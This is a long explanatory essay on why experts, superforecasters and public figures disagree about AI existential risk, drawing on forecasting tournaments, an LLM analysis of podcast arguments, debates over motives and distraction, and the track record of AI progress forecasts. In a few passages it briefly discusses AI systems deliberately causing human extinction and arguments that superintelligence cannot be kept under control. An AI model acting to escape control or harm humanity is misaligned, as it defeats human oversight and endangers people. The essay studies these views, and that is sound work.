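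The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100, and the concerned group's median was 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. Sceptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people and that AI's physical skills would lag behind its mental ones. They also gave a 20% chance that society would develop powerful AI by 2100 without deploying it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Much of this resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will diffuse slowly, though they expect the delay to last decades and the sceptics' figures imply centuries.

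The agreement over a thousand years is weaker than it looks from the totals, because the groups were partly worried about different outcomes. For the period up to 2100, sceptics gave a 4% chance that people would misuse AI in a way that caused a large fall in well-being, while the concerned gave 2%. For AI deliberately causing extinction, the median was 0.02% among sceptics and 12% among the concerned. There is also no evidence that anyone can forecast over such long periods. Most research on forecasting skill covers questions that resolve within two years.

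The project selected people for disagreeing about a probability, but some sceptics were alarmed by their own low estimates. One, whom the report calls Gus, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying in the same way as they would to a 25% chance. A 1% chance of that many deaths is an expected loss of about 48 million lives.

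### Two starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues came to think that many of the disagreements were not really about AI. The sceptics tended to start by observing that the world usually changes slowly. New technologies take a long time to develop and spread, people respond to dangers as they appear, and past predictions of sudden upheaval have often been wrong. From that starting point, a prediction of human extinction within 77 years looks like an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

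The concerned group also wanted extraordinary evidence for extraordinary claims, but they thought the extraordinary claim was that people would go on living safely alongside something much more intelligent. They started from the fact that, on most continents, many large mammals died out after humans arrived. On this view, AI far more capable than people would put humanity in serious danger, even if no one can describe exactly how the catastrophe would happen.

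These starting points lead people to calculate the risk differently. Teshi, a concerned participant, noted that sceptics tend to list what must go wrong for humanity to die out, while people like Teshi list what must go right for it to survive. Suppose each list has five independent items. If each disaster has a 25% chance of happening, the chance of extinction is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If each safeguard has a 95% chance of working, the chance that all five work is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, which leaves a 23% risk of extinction. These invented figures are close to the two groups' medians, although nobody in the example is especially pessimistic about any single step.

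Both calculations assume that the items on each list are independent. One very capable, badly aligned AI system might make all five disasters likely at once, which would make the sceptics' figure too low. If one safeguard worked well enough, the others might not be needed, and the concerned side's figure would be too high. The larger dispute is about which list to write, and arguing over the individual percentages would not address it.

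The two groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Sceptics thought that long chains of theoretical reasoning usually fail in practice, and preferred to look at how often similar things had happened before. Concerned participants replied that nothing similar enough had happened before. Rosenberg and colleagues say this could frustrate both sides. A concerned reader who wanted a rebuttal of a specific argument would find sceptics repeating that the future is hard to predict, and a sceptic who asked exactly how AI would kill everyone might not get an answer.

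Some independent evidence suggests that the difference goes beyond AI. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for every extinction risk, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, but the gap was much larger for AI. A general tendency to expect disaster could therefore explain only part of the AI gap. The other evidence for a worldview difference is the researchers' interpretation of what participants wrote. They did not measure participants' worldviews beforehand and test whether those predicted the forecasts, so "worldview" may partly be a label for disagreement that the other explanations don't account for.

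These starting points are not completely fixed. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans appeared. This is the project's clearest case of an argument changing someone's estimate, and it happened when the discussion turned to the comparison on which the forecast was based. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts in the tournament did about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, so it is not yet clear from their accuracy which group has the better forecasting habits.

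### Eight years of podcast interviews

Bringing opponents together to study their disagreement is slow and limits how many people can take part. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, instead used language models to analyse what people had already said in public. They studied 491 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026, in which he interviews many prominent people in AI, typically for two or three hours.

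The models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises. They sorted the premises into five kinds:

- *factual*, about what is or has been the case
- *forecast*, about what will happen
- *causal*, about what leads to what
- *evaluative*, about what is good or bad
- *definitional*, about what a term means

Two models did each step separately, and a third compared their work and made the final decision. The models also filled in unstated premises that a guest's argument needed.

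Koçak and colleagues then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones, including arguments by people who had never met. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the conclusions could not both be true. They used models to look for the premises on which each pair clashed and to separate root disagreements from those that settling a root would resolve.

Guests who talk mostly about facts have more factual premises to disagree about, so a simple count of clashes could mislead. For comparison, Koçak and colleagues calculated how often each kind of premise would be involved in a clash if every premise in a pair of arguments were equally likely to be disputed. On this baseline, if 40% of the premises in two arguments were factual, 40% of their clashes would be too.

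| Kind of premise | Expected share of disagreements | Actual share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements were over causes or forecasts, well above the baseline. About half as many as expected were over facts, and definitions made up a small share. The differences in the table are probably too large to be due to chance. The result varied by topic. When guests discussed AI companions, forecasts were no more prominent than expected, and a larger share of the disagreement was about what is valuable in a relationship.

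The two sides can have a low rate of factual disagreement and still see the present differently. People often support a controversial conclusion with facts that nobody would dispute, and the baseline counts each of these facts as another chance to disagree, which lowers the rate.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

One pair is LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so developers can add safeguards as it does, much as engineers made jet engines safer over decades. He thinks people can use good AI systems against any that turn bad. Yampolskiy compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software that can modify itself to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more.

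Of these 23 premises, 12 are factual, so the baseline would expect just over half of the disagreements to be factual. The models found three roots, one of each of these kinds:

| Kind | Question |
|---|---|
| Forecast | Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? |
| Causal | Can good AI systems make failures caused by bad ones recoverable? |
| Factual | Does the history of inventing countermeasures apply to risks that allow no second chance? |

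Koçak and colleagues conclude that the two men do not differ in values, since both regard extinction as unacceptable, and that their dispute reduces to three questions researchers could study. Four other disagreements, including whether jet engines or perpetual motion is the better analogy, would disappear if the men agreed on the forecast.

This classification makes a long argument much easier to follow, but it is open to question. The factual and causal roots both rely on Yampolskiy's premise that an existential risk allows no second chance, so they may not be independent. It is also hard to see how anyone could check, as one checks a fact, whether past countermeasures apply to an unprecedented danger.

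LeCun could accept that permanent safety is impossible to guarantee. Any jet engine could fail, but people still fly because they accept a small risk. Yampolskiy's argument is alarming only to someone who thinks AI must meet a much higher standard. Like Anna and Ben, the two men may accept different amounts of risk, which is partly a matter of values. The models may have failed to detect this difference because neither man stated his standard.

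Koçak and colleagues checked part of the models' work. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation and found no invented content. But the students compared the arguments with model-written summaries, and they did not check the later judgements about where two arguments clashed or what kind of clash it was. The percentages in the table depend on those judgements.

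One host also chose all the podcast's guests, many of them technologists, and his questions shape which premises they state. Guests talking to a large audience may choose arguments that sound convincing over those that convinced them. Pairing every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one produced thousands of comparisons, but these came from only 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. The results describe how these guests argue in public, and may not apply to the academics in Field's survey or to people who worry about AI because of their jobs.

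### Why they hold the premises they do

According to both studies, people on opposite sides can have similar views of current AI, or even expect similar abilities by 2100, and still disagree about what those abilities will cause. Koçak and colleagues cite the adversarial collaboration as independent evidence that the dispute comes from forecasts and causal beliefs rather than moral conflict.

That support is weaker than it looks. Rosenberg and colleagues mainly asked participants how likely various events were, and moral values should not affect a well-reasoned estimate of probability. Such a study would find little moral conflict even if the participants disagreed deeply about how much risk is acceptable or what governments should give up to reduce it. Gus's remark about a 1% risk suggests that these moral questions were relevant, but the project was not designed to measure participants'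 answers to them.

The podcast study could also miss differences in how people judge evidence. The investor Marc Andreessen told Fridman that arguments about existential risk make no testable predictions and amount to religious speculation. He was objecting to the reasoning as well as the conclusion. Koçak and colleagues class disputes about what counts as good evidence as "evaluative", along with disputes about what is desirable, and acknowledge that their scheme does not properly distinguish them from disputes about the world. The worldview difference that Rosenberg and colleagues describe would therefore be hard to see in the podcast study's percentages.

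They are optimistic that accumulating evidence can resolve disagreements about forecasts and that research can resolve those about causes. The adversarial collaboration suggests that this could take a very long time. Its participants mostly disagreed about questions that later events will settle, yet they expected the answer to the best shared question resolving by 2030 to close only about a twentieth of the typical gap between the two sides.

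Neither study can show why one person's argument starts from how slowly things change and another's from species that were displaced. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest professional training, personality, knowledge of AI and social incentives as explanations, but did not test them. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why guests argue as they do. Someone who became alarmed after working through the evidence might state the same premises as someone who was alarmed first and then looked for reasons. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change a person's belief in one premise and see whether the conclusion changed too.

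Conditional forecasts imitate that experiment by asking people to imagine the change. METR (2025) and the institute used them again in a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, asking what hypothetical test results would imply about AI speeding up its own development. But people may not know how they would react. In the adversarial collaboration, concerned participants considered a future in which AI had killed people in two events, the second worse than the first. After ten minutes' thought, their median estimate of existential catastrophe in that case was 37%. When they spent an hour on a similar question, the median was 17%, lower than their estimate without any such disaster.

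Concerned participants also tended to say that particular AI policies would not change their estimates much. But some of these participants lowered their estimates substantially because governments began to pay more attention to AI during the project.

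## Do loyalties and interests decide who is alarmed?

Rosenberg and colleagues did not test social incentives, but other writers explain the differences in alarm mainly by loyalty and self-interest. They argue that some people are calm because they have taken a side in a larger dispute over technology, while others are alarmed because they benefit from it or because their friends are alarmed.

### One dial for all progress

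Zvi Mowshowitz offered an explanation of this kind for why some observers are calm about AI in his 2023 essay *The Dial of Progress*. The economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen had just published replies to warnings about AI, and Mowshowitz found their arguments "bizarrely poor". He considered both men highly intelligent and well-meaning, so he looked for a reason they would argue that way.

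His theory was that they think public debate cannot handle fine distinctions. As he described their view, society has a single policy dial that sets how freely people can build and invent in every field, from housing and energy to AI. Society prospers when the dial is turned up and declines when it is turned down. Ideally, they would make a narrow exception for AI that might kill everyone, but they expect any talk of AI danger to turn the whole dial down and to produce rules that favour established companies without making anyone safer. They therefore oppose such talk whether or not it is accurate.

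Whether this makes sense depends on how far caution spreads. Suppose warnings about AI would lead to safety testing worth 10 units, but would also encourage restrictions in other fields, which would do 40 units of harm if the caution spread to them fully. The warnings do more harm than good if more than a quarter of the caution spreads. Someone who expects 10% to spread should welcome the warnings, and someone who expects 50% should resist them, even if the two agree on how dangerous AI is.

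Mowshowitz compared this with Covid-19. The best policy would have weighed each measure separately, but people mostly fought over whether to do more or less in general. In March 2020 the economist Robin Hanson proposed allowing small groups to infect themselves deliberately and then isolate. Cowen replied that in practice this would be a weak lockdown, because governments could send only "a very blunt set of messages". Mowshowitz also saw limits to the parallel. People gradually learned to treat outdoor gatherings differently from indoor ones and to worry less about surfaces, and he credited those who had kept pressing for such distinctions.

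He thought the one-dial picture was partly true but incomplete, and he shared much of the outlook behind it. If he controlled the dial, he would turn it up as far as it would realistically go, even though he thought AI might kill everyone. He expected a more prosperous and hopeful society to make better decisions about AI. He also thought that if AI had its own dial, progress elsewhere would reduce the pressure to push AI so hard.

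Mowshowitz therefore offered believers in the dial several trades. People who feared extinction could campaign harder for housing, energy and other useful technology, while the believers worked on those fields and stayed out of the public argument about extinction. The worried side could work more through companies and officials, where distinctions might survive, in return for the believers' support there. It could also ask for equal investment in safety and capability instead of a slowdown, an idea from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Above all, Mowshowitz wanted both sides to discuss openly how far the theory was true and what would change their minds.

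### What Cowen and Andreessen wrote

This was Mowshowitz's interpretation, and the two men themselves gave other reasons for their views. Cowen's spring 2023 essay *There Is No Turning Back on AI* argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radical technology, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He was distressed to read of people arguing themselves into alarm. He thought people become more pessimistic the longer they discuss the future, because destruction is much easier to describe than a world that holds together.

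Cowen supported research on alignment and had funded some of it, but his advice was to "take the plunge". He did not think society could choose to stand still, because the stable period that most Americans had known was ending anyway. He also wanted the United States to keep its lead over China.

Agnosticism about each scenario does not make the total risk small. If AI could cause a catastrophe in 100 mutually exclusive ways, each with a 0.2% chance, the overall chance would be 20%. Cowen could answer that good outcomes also come in many forms that nobody can foresee. But someone who cannot tell whether good or bad outcomes are more likely has little reason to be confident that the plunge is either safe or unsafe.

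The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cowen replied that June in *What the AI 'extinction' warning gets wrong*, predicting that the statement would backfire. He argued that the word "extinction" would draw in national security officials, who would want American AI to advance faster because their priority is to defeat foreign rivals. He also noted that the best-known signers were clustered on the West Coast, and asked where the community bankers and car dealers were. Finally, he objected that the statement recommended no policies, whereas scientists who saw an asteroid coming would presumably recommend some.

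In *Where the AI extinction warning goes wrong* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen added that these arguments did not depend on any particular view of the risk. That fits the dial theory, since he was judging a warning largely by its political effects. But he also gave his own forecast that AI's current path did not pose a risk of extinction. The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes him as saying he had "never been convinced" that AI would destroy the world.

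Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, was far more enthusiastic, calling AI possibly the best thing civilisation has ever created and its development a moral obligation. He argued that AI is code with no goals of its own, owned and controlled by people, and that it will not come alive any more than a toaster will. He described the public mood as a moral panic, though he accepted that a panic can grow out of a legitimate concern. Shin (2023) reported in *Fortune* that Andreessen said he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. A believer in the policy dial would want to intervene then, but so would anyone who sincerely thought that AI was safe and that harmful rules were on the way.

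### Replies to the dial theory

Some readers denied that there is only one dial. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's site pointed out that most people want governments to regulate superweapons and don't regard this as opposing progress. Another, replying on LessWrong, blamed the crude messages of the pandemic on officials who assumed the public could not understand anything subtler. Officials said masks did not work when they could have explained that hospitals needed them most. If this is right, the theory is partly self-fulfilling, because leaders who believe it won't offer the public a more subtle message.

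The same reader suspected that people tell themselves this story so they can feel clever about using tactics they would condemn in others. Mowshowitz was explaining the tactics, not defending them, and he asked both sides to stop. But his theory makes bad arguments harder to correct, because someone who chooses an argument for its effect on the dial has no reason to drop it when a critic finds a mistake.

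It also attributes a hidden strategy to people who may simply have meant what they wrote, and readers easily came up with other explanations. One thought Cowen and especially Andreessen had reached their conclusions before considering the arguments in detail, as people often do. Another suggested that Cowen was secretly trying to help worried people make a better public case, but Mowshowitz doubted this because the advice about car dealers was so unhelpful. A third proposed that Andreessen's optimism was good for business because it attracts start-ups and investors. This reader also called him a NIMBY, someone who opposes building near their own home, which seems inconsistent with his wish for faster progress everywhere.

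The two men's published writing can't settle which of these accounts is correct. Even Cowen's funding of alignment research fits both main accounts, because a sincere agnostic might fund it as a precaution, and a believer in the dial might help quietly while opposing public alarm. A sincere difference in forecasts requires the fewest assumptions, and Cowen stated such a forecast himself. One way to test the dial theory would be to show critics of AI warnings a policy that could not affect any other technology. If fear of a wider clampdown explains their opposition, most of it should disappear.

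Hanson is also calm because he openly favours speeding up progress as much as possible, and expects very different, machine-based descendants to replace biological humans. Mowshowitz would consider that extinction. Hanson objected to the word, asking whether our ancestors of a million years ago are "extinct" because we have changed so much since. The two largely agree about what may happen, but disagree about whether it would be terrible.

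### Who gains from alarm?

Motives can explain alarm just as easily. Andreessen borrowed an idea from economics about Prohibition, the United States' ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they believed alcohol was ruining society, and bootleggers profited from the ban by selling alcohol illegally. He thinks AI has Baptists, who sincerely fear catastrophe, and bootleggers, company heads who would make more money if regulation shut out start-ups and freely available models. He expects the bootleggers to win, as he believes the big banks did after the 2008 financial crisis. He also suspects that some researchers confess guilt to claim credit for important work, and that people with salaries in AI safety are "paid to be doomers".

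Other critics say that companies benefit from talk of danger because it makes their products seem powerful. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* points out that Elon Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, promoted both grand technological promises and fears of an AI apocalypse. Such warnings kept them in the news and supported their image as visionaries. The article acknowledges that they may also have believed what they said.

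Companies with a similar interest in selling AI have taken opposite positions, which is hard to explain if that interest decides who is alarmed. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, argued that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions. Meta's position could be explained by the fact that it gave its models away and had more to lose from strict rules, but an explanation that can be adjusted to fit any position after the fact predicts very little. In Field's small survey, people in industry were also the most inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated. Hinton left Google mainly so that he could criticise the industry freely.

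Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that fear of extinction had increased investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion, while such fears were spreading. They think a simpler explanation for both is ChatGPT, which attracted investors and made people worry about where AI was heading. They add that powerful industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products, and that exaggerating them would be a risky way to avoid regulation.

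### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

Even sincere fear of extinction might do harm by drawing attention away from what AI is already doing. *Nature* made this case in a 2023 editorial, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial at length in a reply. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explain in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* how this distraction could happen. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, and people copy one another's worries. Policies can also conflict. Limits on releasing models openly might help prevent a dangerous system from spreading, but could make it harder to inspect AI or to stop a few companies from dominating it.

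*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed mainly in content. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

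If reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read the extinction headlines should have rated those harms lower. The table shows how the headlines changed the ratings. The p-value, adjusted for the many hypotheses tested, is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted p-value |
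|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Can AI cause them? (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Can AI cause them? (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they? (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they? (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How large an impact? (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How large an impact? (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is clear enough to rule out chance. The one decrease, in perceived impact in the second study, narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The third study did not reproduce it, although it had more participants and each rated every outcome instead of one chosen at random. The headlines did make people more inclined to think that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale.

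Hoes and Gilardi also found that participants worried more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Mowshowitz points out in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* (2025) that participants considered immediate harms more likely, which is unsurprising because those harms are already happening, but rated the two about equal in impact.

In the experiments, reading a few alarming headlines did not make people care noticeably less about bias or job losses. But the experiments do not show what happens when a legislature has time for only one AI bill, or a foundation has only one grant to give. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, also leaves those institutional questions open.

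The limited evidence about institutions gives the distraction claim little support. Swoboda and colleagues note that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, and that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. They also cite data showing that public interest in AI ethics and funding for organisations that work on it did not decline as fear of extinction spread. They concede there may be some trade-offs, since cleaning biased training data might do nothing to prevent extinction. These few, mostly American examples from 2023 and 2024 cannot rule out a smaller or slower effect.

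Mowshowitz quotes Arvind Narayanan, who still expects AI to spread slowly, as saying that he was wrong about distraction, both for individual opinion and for the groups that influence policy. Narayanan now thinks that campaigners on present harms and campaigners on extinction have often benefited from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

Concern about present harms might also draw attention away from extinction. Mowshowitz believes that officials in Washington came to distrust the word "safety" because they associated it with campaigns about AI ethics, and that this made it harder to interest them in extinction. One of his readers pointed out that Hoes and Gilardi's finding does not settle whether present harms distract people from existential ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work mainly for campaigning and communications organisations,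 argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that people respond more to threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, extinction competes only weakly with those threats for public attention.

Experts also spread their concern widely, and no single risk dominated. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the experts in the MIT study each chose the three of 24 kinds of AI risk that worried them most for the next five years. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have picked each risk. The largest share, 26.8%, chose weapons and cyberattacks, followed by concentrated power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%).

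### When friends agree

Alarm could also spread within a close community. New Lines Magazine traces much of the fear of AI to LessWrong, whose members had spent years "obsessing over one thing above all others". Andreessen compares the movement to an apocalyptic cult. If this explanation is right, members keep hearing from each other that AGI is only a few years away, and each new forecast makes the next one seem more reasonable.

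Suppose Maria thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within five years. She then reads a report that would be twice as likely to appear if AGI were that close as if it were not, which should raise her estimate to 33%. Five friends tell her that they have also become more confident. Her estimate should rise to 94% if each friend had separate evidence as strong as hers, but stay at 33% if they had all read the same report. A close community can therefore become far too confident by counting the same evidence several times, even if every member reasons sincerely. A community of sceptics could become too calm in the same way.

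In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether a participant's peers would change their minds. Participants were forecasting a future in which their peers had already done so, and something must have caused the change. A sceptic who learns that most other sceptics have become worried by 2030 can reasonably infer that there is strong new evidence, without knowing what it is, so the result need not mean that participants followed the crowd. The question also covered every event that might persuade those peers, whereas most of the others concerned a single event.

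Conformity would produce the same forecasts as learning from peers, and the study was not designed to separate the two. Researchers could separate them by telling all participants that their peers had changed their minds, and telling some that these peers had all relied on one source the participant had already read. Participants told about the shared source should barely change their forecasts if they were using peers as a source of information. If they wanted to agree with the group, they would change their forecasts anyway, and probably more in front of colleagues than in private.

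### What a motive can show

Nearly everyone in this dispute has some stake in it, so ignoring those who do would leave few informed people to listen to. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, which would suffer from rules that protect large companies. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who helped write the essay on distraction, is a vice president at Google. Risto Uuk, one of the critics of the distraction argument, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

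A speaker's motives affect how much weight their word deserves. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous, and an executive who profits from hype would warn of danger 90% of the time if it were real and 80% of the time if it were not. The warning should raise the listener's estimate only to about 22%. If the speaker would warn just 10% of the time when there was no danger, the estimate should rise to 69%. Learning of the executive's motive should therefore return the listener to roughly 20%, but it gives them no reason to go lower. An investor's reassurance should count for just as little if the investor was equally likely to offer it whether or not AI was dangerous.

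Listeners who can check an argument for themselves do not have to rely on the speaker's honesty. Andreessen accepted this, writing that it was not enough to "impugn their motives", but then devoted much of his answer on extinction to motives and cults. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, agrees with Andreessen's conclusion on extinction because he sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone. But he objected that calling people members of a cult does nothing to answer whether AI will kill us.

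## Whose expectations have come closer to what happened?

A forecast can be checked against events, whatever the forecaster's motives, if it includes a date and something to measure. People who expected slow AI progress and people who expected fast progress have both made such forecasts, and both have sometimes been badly wrong.

### Four years of progress in one

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well the best AI systems would do on four benchmarks each June through 2025. One benchmark, MATH, is a set of competition problems, and the best system at the time solved 6.9% of them. The forecasters, who competed for prizes on the platform Hypermind, expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much progress.

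The score in June 2022 was 50.3%. Almost all the progress the forecasters had expected over four years had happened in less than one. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams on many subjects, predicting 57.1% when the result was 67.5%. Both results were outside the range they had thought 90% likely. But they were too optimistic about a test of whether systems still recognise images altered to fool them. They predicted 70.4%, and the best system scored 66.6%. This is unlikely to reassure anyone worried about safety, because ability grew faster than expected while resistance to attack grew more slowly.

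Barnett (2021) asked a similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. The best score at the start of 2025 was 94.8%.

Forecasters can learn from a miss like this. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) checked predictions he had published in July 2022, just after the first results. In June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, slightly above it. The Metaculus crowd did a little better. The Hypermind forecasters had expected about 72.5% on MMLU, so their forecast was far too low for the second year in a row.

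In explaining his forecast, Steinhardt had listed ways MATH scores might improve and assumed that only some would work, but most did. He had also left out one way, which is that larger models usually learn from more data as well. People who judge future progress by the improvements they can already name may expect too little for the same reason.

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), predicted results on some of the same benchmarks. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that later occurred.

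| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

The experts, who were also more worried about extinction, assigned these results about two and a half times as much probability on average. Even so, they gave each of the four less than a 50% chance.

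In climate technology, specialists expected faster change than superforecasters did and were further from the truth. Domain experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 320,000. The machines captured about 10,000. The AI experts may therefore have done better partly because specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, and in AI that expectation happened to be closer to the truth.

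The surprises in mathematics continued after the institute's check. FrontierMath is a benchmark of extremely hard problems from Epoch AI. When its hardest part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best systems. That rise took 14 months, compared with about three years for a similar rise in scores on MATH.

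### Predictions that ran ahead of events

Forecasts that AI would soon replace people have a longer history of failure. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, but in 1985 they could do very little of it.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still train and employ radiologists. AI has matched specialists at spotting disease in scans in some tests, so Hinton was much closer about that skill than about the occupation. Self-driving cars had a similar gap between a working demonstration and a dependable service. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla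 had none in 2020, although other companies' driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities.

*AI 2027* is the best-documented recent case of short timelines being pushed back. In the winter after its publication, newspapers reported that its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had delayed his date for the possible destruction of humanity. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected that the reports compared different measures. The newspapers had compared the authors' most likely year, 2027, with later estimates of the median, the year by which AI had an even chance of reaching the same point. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029 has 2027 as the most likely year but a median in 2030 or later.

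Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. But that median had moved by the time they published. The table gives the two men's medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The earliest figures are rough reconstructions.

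| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

On a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's date moved about two and a half years later after publication, and Lifland's about three and a half. Both had previously moved much further in the other direction. Lifland's median became 29 years earlier between 2021 and April 2025, with the first of those changes coming after he badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. A critic who starts counting in April 2025 will see forecasters pushing their dates later, while one who starts in 2021 will see forecasters who expected too little progress and then overcorrected somewhat.

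They have since shortened their timelines again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The automated coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the project's timelines slightly more.

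The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as forecast. At that pace, a step forecast to take a year would take about 18 months. By mid-2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, had reached 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

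By August the project put the pace at 70–90%. Some of that increase may come from a change in what it graded, because it dropped its old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. In the scenario, China brings its AI projects together by mid-2026 and gives priority to acquiring computing power, but the project saw no sign of this. Someone who had expected half the scenario's pace would have been closer than the scenario on the February grade, but further off at the middle of the August range. The graders also wrote the scenario. Their choice of weights affected the February grade, which would have been 75% if they had averaged the individual predictions.

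Kokotajlo's earlier record is a reason to take him seriously. Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the date on Kokotajlo's 2021 post *What 2026 Looks Like* might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years.

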